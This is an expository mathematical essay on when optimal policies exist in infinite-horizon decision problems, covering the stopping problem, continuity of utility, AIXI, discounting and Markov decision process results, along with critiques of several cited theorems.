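The characterisation of optimal policies as thrifty and equalising leads to the same conclusion. When utility is continuous, events after a late enough step can change it by at most ε, so the value still attainable exceeds what the agent's policy will collect by at most ε. Every policy is therefore equalising. The supremum rule is always thrifty, so the resulting policy is best. The agent can break ties as it likes, although they could trap it in the example where stopping at step 5 was worth 1.

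Since Mennen required continuity only in the actions, the theorem allows some preferences about the infinite future. For example, an agent could value worlds in which a certain star pulsates forever, as long as its own actions don't affect the star.

### Jumps up and jumps down

Continuity forbids utility from jumping up or down at a limit, but only downward jumps can prevent a best policy from existing. Upper semicontinuity is a weaker condition that forbids only downward jumps. It requires that if an infinite history has utility below some number y, then some finite beginning of that history already guarantees utility below y.

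The existence proof needs only a small change if the utility function is upper semicontinuous rather than continuous. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* and *On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026), a paper about agents for whom information is costly, both use upper semicontinuity. The second paper relies on the two facts needed here. If a function is bounded above and upper semicontinuous, its expectation is upper semicontinuous too, and an upper semicontinuous function on a compact set has a maximum. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) establishes the first fact for discounted problems with infinitely many states. To see why a best policy exists, take a sequence of policies that converges to some policy and whose expected utilities approach the supremum. The expected utility of the limiting policy is at least the limit of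 theirs, so it equals the supremum.

The supremum rule still works too, because Lemma 1 does not depend on continuity and the theorem uses Lemma 2 only to rule out a drop.

Mennen gave a reader an example showing that a best policy can exist even when the utility function is not continuous. The agent can wait, stop, or take a third action that reduces utility by 1,000 if taken before stopping. Stopping at step n gives 1 − 1/n, and waiting forever gives 1. The third action remains available however long the agent has waited, so a history can match waiting forever for any number of steps and still have a utility of −1,000. Utility is therefore discontinuous, but it jumps up at the limit, and waiting forever is the best policy.

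Upper semicontinuity is not necessary for a best policy to exist either. In an example of Demski's, the agent receives 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. Utility is not upper semicontinuous here, because it drops by 20 in the limit where the press is delayed forever. Pressing at once is still a best policy, because no later press is worth more, but the supremum rule also permits the agent to wait forever, because pressing and waiting tie at every step.

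### AIXI with a general utility function

Wyeth and Hutter make continuity part of the definition of their agent. AIXI weighs hypotheses about its environment, and some of these stop predicting after finitely many observations. If one interprets this as a chance that the agent dies, histories can be finite, and the utility function must assign values to them too. For continuity, Wyeth and Hutter therefore also require that the utilities of longer and longer beginnings of an infinite history, treated as complete lives, approach the utility of that history. The utility function can be any continuous function that takes no negative values.

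Their version of the stopping problem is Example 15, headed "Caution", where they remark that its utility function is well defined but not continuous. For continuous functions, they state that a best policy exists because the space of histories is compact, "by an argument similar to" a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter, but they do not write the argument out. Wyeth's post *AIXI with general utility functions* (December 2025) describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs and advises most people to wait for a journal version.

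The claim is still correct, and the proof above covers it if we treat death as an extra observation that repeats forever. Every finite history then becomes infinite, and the number of possible observations stays finite.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem concerns agents that maximise a weighted sum of rewards between 0 and 1. Instead of continuity, they assume that for any ε > 0 there is a step after which no policy has more than ε of expected weighted reward still to come. Two policies that agree up to that step can differ in expected utility by at most ε, so expected utility is a continuous function of the policy. Since the set of policies is compact, some policy maximises it.

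The word "uniformly" is essential. Wyeth and Hutter cite the result as Theorem 8, its number in an earlier version, *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011); in the 2013 preprint it is Theorem 10. The 2011 version assumes only that the reward still to come tends to 0 for each policy separately. The stopping problem without discounting satisfies this assumption, because an agent that stops at step n receives no reward after step n, and an agent that never stops receives no reward at all. But the problem has no best policy, so the 2011 theorem is false as stated. The later, uniform assumption excludes the stopping problem, because at every step some policies still have a reward of almost 1 to come.

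Wyeth and Hutter make a similar slip. One of their theorems concerns utility functions that a program can approximate from below, by printing a rising sequence of numbers that converges to the utility. They infer that such functions are continuous, but the stopping problem is a counterexample. A program can print 0 until it reads that the agent has stopped at step n, and then print 1 − 1/n. These numbers converge to the right utility in every history, including the one in which the agent waits forever. Approximation from below rules out upward jumps at a limit but allows drops, whereas to guarantee a best policy we need to rule out drops and can allow upward jumps. Unless the theorem separately assumes continuity, its maximum over policies should be a supremum. A function that a program can approximate from above is upper semicontinuous, and so does guarantee a best policy.

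Wyeth and Hutter planned to study a larger class of utility functions that are even harder to compute. In June 2026 they published *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, which Wyeth intended as groundwork for the study of AIXI. It classifies functions by how far they are from being computable, but does not address whether a best policy exists. Judging by their titles, Wyeth's listed posts up to August 2026 do not include a sequel on general utility functions.

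### How discounting produces continuity

The most common way to obtain a continuous utility function is to discount. Suppose that each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and that a reward at step t counts for γᵗ times its size, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If two histories agree for the first n steps, their utilities differ by at most

γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + γⁿ⁺³ + … = γⁿ⁺¹/(1 − γ).

This bound tends to 0 as n grows, so utility is continuous. The bound is below 0.001 after 87 steps for γ = 0.9 and after 1,145 steps for γ = 0.99.

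Other ways of discounting have the same effect as long as the weights have a finite sum. One example from Lattimore and Hutter is the weights t^(−β) with β above 1, which make the agent look further ahead as it gets older. Hyperbolic discounting, which economists use to describe human impatience, gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + κt) for some positive κ. These weights add up to infinity, so Lattimore and Hutter have to restrict the environments instead.

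In the stopping problem with discounting, stopping at step n is worth γⁿ(1 − 1/n). Waiting from step n to step n + 1 multiplies this value by γn²/(n² − 1), which is at least 1 when n ≤ 1/√(1 − γ). The agent should therefore stop at the first step after 1/√(1 − γ). If 1/√(1 − γ) is a whole number, stopping at that step is equally good.

| Discount factor γ | Best step at which to stop | Discounted value | Payoff without discounting |
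|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.492 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.814 | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 or 1,001 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

As γ approaches 1, the best step at which to stop grows without limit, so the best policies converge to never stopping, which is the worst policy when γ is exactly 1. An agent that cares only about the undiscounted payoff has the same problem choosing a discount factor as it does in the number-naming game, because for any factor below 1, some factor closer to 1 leads to a higher payoff.

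The guarantee also requires the agent to keep the same utility function over time. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and none to later steps. Its current utility function is continuous at every step, but when rewards grow with waiting, the agent keeps postponing them, like the agent that always looks 1,000 steps ahead. With geometric discounting (weights γᵗ), the agent ranks its remaining options the same way at every step, so it carries out its original plan.

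Lattimore and Hutter mention that a discount factor γ can also be interpreted as a risk that the agent dies, with probability 1 − γ at each step. Suppose the agent in the stopping problem does not discount, but has a 1% risk at each step of an accident that leaves it with nothing. Stopping at step n then has an expected utility of 0.99ⁿ(1 − 1/n), so the agent should stop at step 10 or 11. The utility function over histories is still discontinuous, since waiting forever without an accident gives 0. But that history has probability 0 under every policy, so the discontinuity does not affect expected utility. The existence proof uses the continuity of expected utility, and the environment can make expected utility continuous even when the utility function is not.

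### Goals that depend on the infinite future

The main objection to requiring continuity is that it excludes some goals that are easy to understand, such as "press the button at some point" and "visit this place infinitely often". The second goal's utility function is about as far from continuous as possible. If the agent is always free to visit or stay away, every finite history can be followed by infinitely many visits or by no further visits. Whether the agent succeeds doesn't depend on what happens in the first n steps, however large n is.

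Any continuous utility function used to approximate such a goal ranks some history with finitely many visits above one with infinitely many, unless the function is constant. For example, if a visit at step t is worth 1/2ᵗ, an agent that visits at each of the first ten steps and never returns gets about 0.999, while an agent that visits at every step except the first gets 0.5. To prove the general claim, suppose that a continuous utility function never ranks a history with finitely many visits above one with infinitely many. Every history with infinitely many visits is a limit of histories with finitely many, so its utility cannot exceed that of any other history with infinitely many visits. All histories with infinitely many visits therefore have the same utility. Since every history is a limit of such histories, the function is constant.

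Wyeth and Hutter reply that they are concerned with agents that have preferences over events at finite times. They say this restriction is necessary because there is often no optimal policy for bringing about events that depend on the infinite future, and they cite the stopping problem as an example. This defence of continuity is too quick. In the stopping problem, the agent receives its whole payoff at a definite, finite step, and the utility function is discontinuous because later payoffs do not lose importance. Continuity requires a limit on how much the whole future after step n can matter to the agent, and this limit must shrink as n grows. Some agents have preferences of this kind, but an agent can have preferences over events at finite times without meeting this condition.

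The lack of a best policy also doesn't show that a goal is illegitimate. A person who wants to stop eventually, but as late as possible, has an intelligible wish even if no plan fulfils it perfectly. Many discontinuous goals also do have best policies. For example, an agent that wants to visit a place infinitely often, and can visit whenever it likes, can satisfy that goal by visiting at every step.

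A better argument for the requirement comes from learning. A learning algorithm is "probably approximately correct" if, after a bounded amount of experience, it has a high probability of finding a nearly optimal policy. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that such algorithms exist for every objective that is uniformly continuous, meaning that for each ε one step N works for all histories, as above. The paper contrasts this with Yang, Littman and Carbin's (2022) result that goals stated in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually" and "infinitely often", are not learnable in this sense when they concern an infinite future. An agent that must learn how its environment works therefore has a practical reason to avoid such goals. This reason does not apply to the stopping problem, where the agent knows everything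 from the start.

Demski draws the opposite conclusion from the button example. If wanting to press the button at some point is a legitimate preference, then the computability requirement must be dropped. Demski proposes that agents evaluate events instead of complete histories. The agent assigns a probability to pressing the button at each step and a probability to never pressing it, and revises these as time passes, so it need not work out whether it will ever press the button. Each step without a press lowers its expected utility, so it presses at once.

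A reviewer of Demski's post doubted that agents need uncomputable utility functions, and also doubted that the proposal handles them as easily as it seems to. Suppose someone picks a random program at the start, and the button is pressed at step n if the program halts after n steps. An agent can compute the probability of every finite course of events, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Evaluating events directly can therefore be as hard as evaluating whole histories.

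Demski's proposal also leaves the stopping problem unsolved. It would base the agent's expectations on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements before one can prove or refute them. Demski concedes that when delay brings a real benefit, such an agent could put off acting forever while still believing it will act eventually.

### Continuity and the axioms of expected utility

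The best-known axioms of expected utility theory, those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, include one usually called continuity, but it does not require the utility function to be continuous. If it did, anyone who accepted the axioms would have to reject the stopping problem.

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) list the axioms for preferences over probability distributions. The agent can compare any two distributions, its preferences are transitive, and mixing each of two distributions with the same third one in the same proportion does not change their order. The remaining axiom, which they call interpolation, is usually called continuity. Under this axiom, if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then the agent is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and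 C.

The stopping problem satisfies this axiom. Suppose never stopping (A) has a utility of 0, stopping at step 2 (B) has a utility of 0.5, and stopping at step 100 (C) has a utility of 0.99. A gamble that gives C with a probability of about 0.505 and A otherwise has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between it and B. A suitable gamble exists for any three options because the agent ranks gambles by expected utility and all the utilities are real numbers.

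The interpolation axiom concerns small changes in the probabilities of fixed outcomes, whereas continuity of the utility function concerns changes in the outcomes themselves. This kind of continuity makes sense only if some outcomes are closer to one another than others, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms include no notion of closeness between outcomes. They apply equally to a set of unrelated prizes and let the agent assign any utilities to them. An agent can therefore assign utility 0 to waiting forever and 0.99 to stopping at step 100 without violating the axioms.

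Interpolation isn't needed for an optimal policy either. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider an agent that ranks every plan with any chance of an unacceptable event below every plan without one. Suppose that A is such an event, B a mediocre safe outcome and C a good safe outcome. Any mixture that includes A is worse than B, and C on its own is better, so no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The agent therefore violates the interpolation axiom, and no sum of rewards can represent its preferences. But they show that such an agent can still have an optimal policy in problems with a last step.

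One could add an axiom that if every history in a convergent sequence is at least as good as B, then so is the sequence's limit. Preferences in the stopping problem violate this axiom, since stopping at step 10, 11, 12 and so on is better than stopping at step 2, but never stopping is worse. However, for an agent that already maximises expected utility, the axiom is equivalent to upper semicontinuity, so someone who thinks it rational to value waiting forever at 0 has no independent reason to accept it.

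## When Markov decision processes with bounded rewards have an optimal policy

Continuity is a condition on the utilities of infinite histories, which people who set up sequential decision problems rarely write down. They usually describe a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, and then choose a way to combine the rewards over time. The common choices are the discounted sum, the plain sum and the long-run average. For each, whether an optimal policy exists depends largely on the number of states and actions. Every reward below lies between 0 and 1, except in examples with other figures.

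The simplest policies are stationary, meaning that they choose each action based only on the present state, not the date or the past. A process with ten states and two actions in each has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic stationary policies, but infinitely many policies that use the whole history. If no policy can beat all 1,024 stationary ones, comparing those is enough to find an optimal policy.

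### Discounted rewards

Let W(s) be the attainable value in state s, the supremum of the expected discounted reward over all policies that start there. It satisfies the optimality equation

W(s) = sup over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.

If each state has finitely many actions, some action attains the supremum in each state. Choosing one such action for each state gives a stationary policy. This policy is thrifty and, because of discounting, also equalising, so it is optimal. The argument also works for infinitely many states. David Blackwell had studied the case with finitely many states in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962).

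The textbook chapter *Markov decision problems* proves the result for finite processes with an argument that also gives a way to calculate the values W(s). The method starts with any guess at these values, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, and uses the result as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most d, the results differ by at most γd, so repeating the step makes any guess converge to the true values. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than a hundredth of its initial size.

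With infinitely many actions in a state, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose there is one state, and at each step the agent names a positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n. With γ = 0.9 and the first reward counted in full, always naming n is worth 10 − 10/n. The supremum is 10, but every reward is below 1, so no policy reaches it. This is the number-naming game repeated, and discounting does not help because no action is best even in a single step.

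Discounting ensures that, for any ε > 0, the agent can come within ε of the supremum with a stationary policy. In each state, the agent picks an action for which the bracket in the optimality equation is less than ε(1 − γ) below its supremum over actions. The discounted shortfalls add up to less than ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε. In the example, the agent can come within 0.01 of the supremum by naming 1,001 every time.

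Uncountable sets of states and actions raise a further difficulty, because the agent must pick a near-best action in uncountably many states while keeping the policy's expected value well defined. *A Markov Decision Process with Non-Stationary Transition Laws* (Furukawa, 1968) reports Blackwell's 1965 proof that, for any probability distribution over starting states and any ε > 0, some stationary policy is ε-optimal with respect to that distribution. The guarantee may therefore fail for a set of starting states with probability 0. Blackwell had a stronger result for countably many actions.

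### Compact action sets

An exact optimum exists for infinitely many actions if they form a compact set, in the same sense as for policies, and expected return does not drop suddenly at the limit of a sequence of actions. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact set, but the whole numbers do not. Maitra proved that an optimum exists for discounted problems of this kind in *Discounted dynamic programming on compact metric spaces* (1968), and Schäl extended the result to a larger class in *Conditions for Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (1975).

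Schäl gives two sets of conditions, both with compact action sets and upper semicontinuous rewards. The first requires the transition probabilities in each state to depend continuously on the action. The second uses a weaker notion of continuity, but requires it in the state and action jointly. In both cases, the bracketed expression in the optimality equation is an upper semicontinuous function on a compact set, so some action attains the supremum, as one does when the action set is finite.

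Both parts of the condition matter. Adding an action "infinity" with reward 0 makes the action set of the number-naming game compact, but still leaves the agent without an optimal policy. A discontinuity in the transitions can have the same effect. Suppose naming n leads with probability 1 − 1/n to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise to a state that always gives 0. If "infinity" always leads to the second state, every action again has a better alternative, even though the rewards don't depend on the action.

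An optimal policy can exist even when the action sets are not compact. For example, a shopkeeper who can order any quantity of stock has no largest order, but very large orders are foolish. Schäl shows that it is enough for a compact part of each action set to contain the good actions. Dufour and Genadot (2017), in *On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes*, also allow action sets that are not compact. They require rewards to fall without limit along any sequence of actions that goes to infinity, so the agent gains nothing by choosing ever more extreme actions. This condition does not hold in the number-naming game, where larger numbers always give a higher reward.

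*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* gives an example that seems to contradict the theorem. An agent first chooses one of the actions 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which form a compact set because 1/n converges to 0. Action 1/n leads with probability 1/n to a state with reward n, and otherwise to a state with reward 1. Action 0 always leads to the state with reward 1. The agent receives the reward once and nothing afterwards.

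The expected payment is (1/n) · n + (1 − 1/n) · 1 = 2 − 1/n for action 1/n, and 1 for action 0. Discounting multiplies both by γ, so the supremum is 2γ, and no policy reaches it. The transition probabilities are continuous, since the chance of the large payment shrinks to 0 as 1/n does. The values of the policies are also bounded, but the payments are unbounded. A payment of n contributes 1 to the expectation for every n, and this contribution disappears at action 0, the limit of the actions 1/n.

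If no payment could exceed M, for some whole number M, the best choice would be 1/M, with an expected payment of 2 − 1/M. A best choice also exists if the chance of a large payment falls fast enough as the payment grows. When the chance of receiving n is 1/2ⁿ, the expected payment is 1 + (n − 1)/2ⁿ, which is highest at 1.25 for n = 2 and n = 3. So this example shows why the theorem needs a bound on payoffs, or some substitute for one, but it is not a counterexample for an agent with bounded utility. Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, found one substitute, a bound on how far the next expected reward can exceed the present one, and derived ε-optimal stationary policies from it.

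### Total reward without discounting

The stopping problem becomes a Markov decision process if the state records how long the agent has waited. Let the states be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a final state "done". In state n, waiting gives a reward of 0 and leads to state n + 1, while stopping gives a reward of 1 − 1/n and leads to "done", where nothing more happens. The agent tries to maximise the undiscounted sum of its rewards. No policy is optimal, even though every reward and every total lies between 0 and 1 and each state has at most two actions.

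Finite action sets therefore guarantee an optimal policy for discounted rewards but not for total rewards. The missing condition appears in Schäl's theorem, which requires, besides compactness and continuity, that the most reward any policy can expect to collect after step m, over any stretch of time, tends to 0 as m grows. Schäl remarks that this condition makes every policy equalising. Discounting ensures that the condition holds, but the stopping problem violates it.

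The same theorem covers total rewards when every reward is zero or negative, because then no policy can collect anything positive later. An agent with only such rewards therefore has an optimal stationary policy if each state has finitely many actions, even if there are infinitely many states. Positive rewards behave differently because of semicontinuity. When rewards are never positive, the running total can't rise, so a history that ends with a low total already has a low total after finitely many steps. When rewards are never negative, the running total can't fall, and an agent that has received nothing so far may still receive 1 or may wait forever. Total utility can therefore drop at a limit only in the second case.

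For example, suppose that stopping at step n carries a penalty of 1/n and waiting carries none. Never stopping then gives a total penalty of 0, which is optimal. Endless waiting would be bad only if waiting were penalised at particular steps, and the agent could not undo those penalties by stopping later. With infinitely many actions, there may still be no optimal policy even if all rewards are penalties. If the agent must name a number n and receives a penalty of 1/n, naming a larger number always gives a smaller penalty.

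The stopping problem has no optimal policy even if more elaborate policies are allowed. Blackwell's theorem says that if a problem with non-negative rewards and countably many states has an optimal policy, it has a stationary one. *On Stationary Policies* (Orkin, 1974) extends this to uncountably many states, allowing exceptions with probability 0. In *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, Frid (1970) showed that for any fraction λ below 1 and any distribution over starting states, some stationary policy earns at least λ times the supremum from almost every starting state. In the stopping problem with λ = 0.99, the agent can achieve this by waiting in states 1 to 99 and stopping in every later one.

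### Total reward with finitely many states

If there are finitely many states and actions, an optimal stationary policy also exists when rewards are non-negative and undiscounted. For each discount factor below 1, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. There are only finitely many such policies, so one of them, σ, is optimal for a sequence of discount factors that approaches 1. Along this sequence, the discounted value of any policy rises to its undiscounted value. Since σ is at least as good as every other policy at each discount factor in the sequence, it is also at least as good without discounting.

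In the stopping problem, the best stopping step gets later as the discount factor approaches 1, so no single policy stays optimal. This cannot happen in a finite process, because its states cannot record an unlimited number of waits and stopping can give only finitely many different rewards.

*Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* reviews the corresponding results for processes with both positive and negative rewards. A finite process has an optimal stationary policy if the expected total of the positive rewards is finite under every policy and the expected total of the negative rewards is finite under at least one policy. Without some such condition, a policy's total reward may be undefined. For example, if the rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and does not converge.

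The number of actions must be finite as well. In the three-state problem, where the agent picks a number α from 0 to 1/2, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the good state and nothing otherwise. Its expected total reward approaches 1 as α shrinks but never reaches it, as with the long-run average. No policy is optimal, even though the action set is compact and the rewards and transitions are continuous. *A note on the existence of optimal policies* (2000) examines what additional assumptions would give a positive answer to Martin Puterman's question about stationary optimal policies for total rewards and compact action sets.

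### Long-run average reward

The long-run average is the limit of the average reward over the first T steps as T grows, or the lower limit if the averages do not converge. Rewards in any finite stretch of time do not affect it.

With finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy also maximises the long-run average reward. Let σ be the policy from the previous argument, which is optimal for a sequence of discount factors γ tending to 1. Its discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ tends to its long-run average. Any other policy's long-run average is at most the lower limit of its own discounted values multiplied by 1 − γ. Along the sequence, those values are never higher than σ's, so no policy has a higher long-run average than σ.

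With countably many states, this can fail even if each state has only two actions. Suppose the agent starts at level 1 and at each level n either climbs to the next level, which gives no reward, or settles and receives 1 − 1/n at every step from then on. Settling at level 100 gives a long-run average of 0.99, since the 99 steps of climbing don't affect it. Climbing forever gives 0. This is the stopping problem with the reward spread over all later steps, so again no policy reaches the supremum of 1.

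The result changes if settling is not final. Let the agent stay at level n for a single step, receive 1 − 1/n, and then decide again whether to climb. It can now stay for n steps at each level n before moving on. By the time it leaves level 100 it has collected 4,950 in 5,150 steps, an average of about 0.96. By the time it leaves level 1,000 the average is about 0.996, and in the limit it is 1. So an optimal policy exists, but no deterministic stationary policy is optimal, because such a policy either stays at some level forever or climbs forever. (Random choice can take the place of counting: an agent that climbs from level n with probability 1/n at each step also has a long-run average of 1.)

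*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) notes that stationary policies need not be optimal when there are countably many states, and surveys conditions under which they are. How much memory an agent needs depends on its goal. *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (2021) considers an agent that wants to maximise the probability that its long-run average reward is at least 0. The agent needs to track only the number of steps and the reward so far to come within ε of the supremum. Tracking these two quantities is also enough for an optimal policy where one exists.

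For some goals, an optimal policy is simpler than the near-optimal ones. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) proves that if the goal is to visit certain states infinitely often and an optimal policy exists, then some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Near-optimal policies for the same goal may have to change over time, as in Hill's example, where the gambler must keep moving to safer gambles.

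One way to restore the existence of an optimal policy is to ensure that the agent keeps returning to the same state. Hordijk, in *Regenerative Markov decision models*, shows that stationary optimal policies exist for countably many states under a condition that guarantees a return to a fixed state. In the climbing problem with final settling, the agent never returns to a level it has left. Suppose instead that an accident sends it back to level 1 with probability 1% at the end of every step. If it settles at level n each time, its long-run average reward is 0.99ⁿ⁻¹(1 − 1/n). Settling at level 10 or 11 is then optimal, with an average of about 0.82, because longer climbs leave too little time to collect rewards.

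The climbing problem has no optimal policy even though the long-run average agrees with other ways of treating the distant future. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the best discounted value times 1 − γ approaches 1. The best average over T steps also approaches 1 as T grows, and the supremum of the long-run average is 1. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* cites another countable process, by Lehrer and Sorin, with finitely many actions and no randomness, in which all three values differ. In that example, for small enough ε, no single policy is within ε of optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

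### Unusual ways of valuing the rewards

Even a finite process can lack an optimal policy if the agent combines its rewards in a less common way. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states. In state 1, the agent can stay and receive 1, or move to state 2 and receive 0. In state 2, it receives 3/2 at every step forever. Its payoff is half the discounted sum of its rewards, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, plus half their long-run average.

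Moving at step n gives 5/4 − 1/2ⁿ⁺², while never moving gives 1. The long-run average is higher if the agent eventually moves, and the discounted sum is higher the later it moves. The stopping problem therefore also arises in a process with two states and three rewards. Neither part of the payoff would cause the problem alone, because an agent maximising only the discounted sum would never move, and one maximising only the average could move at any time.

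Their main result concerns agents that weigh the steps by a diffuse charge. Such a charge gives every set of steps a weight. The set of all steps weighs 1, and each single step weighs 0. If two sets have no steps in common, the weight of their union is the sum of their weights, but this need not hold for infinitely many sets. The long-run average corresponds to charges that weigh each set by its frequency, so the odd steps, for example, weigh 1/2.

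Abraham Neyman proved in 2023 that finite processes have an optimal stationary policy for every charge that respects the "time value of money", meaning that one stream of rewards is at least as good as another if its running total is never lower. Flesch and colleagues found a process and a diffuse charge for which no policy is optimal. At each odd step of the process, the agent chooses to receive either 1 now and 0 at the next step, or 0 now and 1 at the next step. The charge spreads half its weight evenly over the odd steps. It puts the other half on the even steps, and all of that half lies on the multiples of 4, on the multiples of 8, and on the multiples of every higher power of 2.

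An agent that takes the later reward only at multiples of 2ⁿ collects the whole second half and gives up a small part of the first. Its payoff is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or about 0.999 for n = 10. To reach 1, it would have to take the later reward on a vanishing share of steps, but such a set of steps has no weight in the second half under this charge, so the agent would lose that half entirely. The proof also covers randomised policies. Neyman's condition fails because taking every reward immediately keeps the running total at least as high as under any other policy, yet its payoff under this charge is only 1/2.

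With a different charge, the same process has an optimal policy, but no stationary policy is optimal. If the charge puts half its weight on steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the other half on steps 4, 8, 12 and so on, an agent that alternates between the earlier and the later reward gets 1. Every stationary policy, randomised or not, gets 1/2.

An agent may also rank policies by the whole probability distribution of the total reward, rather than just its expected value. For example, it might want the highest chance of exceeding some threshold. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025) study such agents in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*. If the process has a last step and finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy exists whenever the ranking is upper semicontinuous in the distribution. The policy can choose each action based on the current state and the reward so far, although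 it may have to randomise.

When the process has no last step, Schäl's compactness argument shows that an optimal policy exists, assuming discounting and a stronger form of continuity. This continuity condition requires that a small shift of probability between nearby totals change the agent's evaluation only in proportion to the size of the shift. Under the same assumptions, limits of policies that are optimal for longer and longer deadlines are also optimal.

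They use a small example to show why stationary policies are no longer enough. There is one state, and at each step the agent picks a digit, 0 or 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, the total reward is the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits the agent has picked. To get a total of exactly √2/2, the agent must pick the digits of √2/2, which never settle into a repeating pattern. A stationary policy either picks the same digit every time or tosses the same coin at every step, so it has probability 0 of reaching that total.

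This example has no optimal policy if the agent's utility is instead the total reward when that is below 1, and 0 when it is exactly 1. Picking 1 for n steps and 0 afterwards gives a utility of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, but picking 1 forever gives 0. Discounting makes late rewards contribute little to the total, but an optimal policy may still not exist if utility drops suddenly at a particular total.

For bounded rewards, the main results are as follows.

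| How rewards combine | Condition | Guarantee | Failure just outside the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Finitely many actions in each state | Stationary optimal policy | Naming a number at every step |
| Discounted sum | Countably many states and actions | Stationary ε-optimal policy | |
| Discounted sum | Compact action sets, continuous rewards and transitions | Stationary optimal policy | A limiting action that pays 0 |
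| Sum of gains | Finitely many states and actions | Stationary optimal policy | The stopping problem |
| Sum of costs | Finitely many actions in each state | Stationary optimal policy | Naming n and paying 1/n |
| Long-run average | Finitely many states and actions | Stationary optimal policy | Climbing before settling |
| Half discounted sum, half average | Finitely many states and actions | No general guarantee | |

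## Changing the set of policies

An agent with finitely many policies always has a best one, whatever its utility function. One response to the stopping problem is therefore to keep its utility function and change the set of policies, either by shrinking it to a finite set or by adding new kinds of randomised policy until one reaches the supremum.

### A fixed horizon

The easiest way to shrink the set is to impose a last step m. Without discounting, the best policy is then to stop at step m, so the answer depends entirely on the designer's choice of m. If the designer imposes the horizon only to make the problem finite, a larger m is always better, so no choice of m is best, just as no choice is best in the number-naming game. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best time to stop is step 4 for every horizon of four steps or more, so cutting the problem off at step 100 or step 1,000 gives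 the same answer.

A real deadline is another matter, because it belongs to the problem and nobody has to choose it. But a possible deadline helps only if it is likely enough. Suppose it gives probability q to having no deadline at all. If there is one, the opportunity to stop has a 10% chance of vanishing after each step, and an agent that has not stopped by then gets 0. Stopping at step n has an expected utility of

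(1 − 1/n) · (q + (1 − q) · 0.9ⁿ⁻¹).

As n grows, this approaches q. For q = 0.5, the best time to stop is step 6, which is worth about 0.66. For q = 0.9, every stopping time is worth less than 0.9, but late ones get arbitrarily close to it, so there is again no best policy. A best stopping time exists only up to a q of about 0.78, so in this example an agent that thinks it probably has forever still has a best time to stop if it gives a deadline a probability of at least about 22%.

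### A horizon that moves

Hutter lets AIXI live forever by giving it a new horizon at every step. In the stopping problem, such an agent keeps postponing and never stops, whether it looks ten steps ahead or 1,000, as in the earlier example.

Each time the agent plans, it has finitely many policies to compare, and one of them is best. But it carries out only the first action of each plan, and it ends up waiting forever, which was not the best policy in any of the sets it considered. So it isn't enough for every planning problem to be finite.

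Let mₖ be the last step that the agent considers at step k. The agent stops at the first step k for which mₖ = k, because it then has no later step to consider. It eventually reaches a fixed horizon, but never stops if the horizon always stays ahead of it, whether by ten steps or by a growing number of steps. Hutter's horizons are designed to stay far ahead. In the problem with a discount factor of 0.9, by contrast, looking one step ahead is enough. The discounted values rise until step 4 and fall afterwards, so an agent that compares stopping now with stopping at the next step stops at the right time.

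### Agents as finite machines

Stuart Armstrong gives a more principled reason to shrink the set in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In his main example, God offers a dead person one day in Hell, then two days in Heaven, then Purgatory forever. At the end of each day in Hell, God offers to add another day there and two more in Heaven. Accepting always looks better than leaving, so the person spends eternity in Hell. Utility is unbounded in this example, but Armstrong adds another in which a player names any real number r above 0 and receives 1 − r. Naming r/2 would always have been better, so Armstrong attributes the problem to the infinite set of options rather than the size of the utilities.

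The proposed solution starts from naturalism, here the assumption that the agent's decisions result from deterministic or random physical processes. Suppose the agent thinks for an hour. What it decides will determine its later behaviour, or at least the probabilities of that behaviour. In an hour it can consider only finitely many decisions, such as accepting the deal until day N for some particular N, refusing at once, or thinking for another hour. It can estimate the expected utility of each from what it knows about itself. An agent with perfect self-discipline can expect to carry out a plan to leave on day N, while an agent with none should expect anything other than an immediate refusal to end in eternal Hell. In both cases the agent is comparing finitely many decisions, so at least one of them has the highest estimated expected utility.

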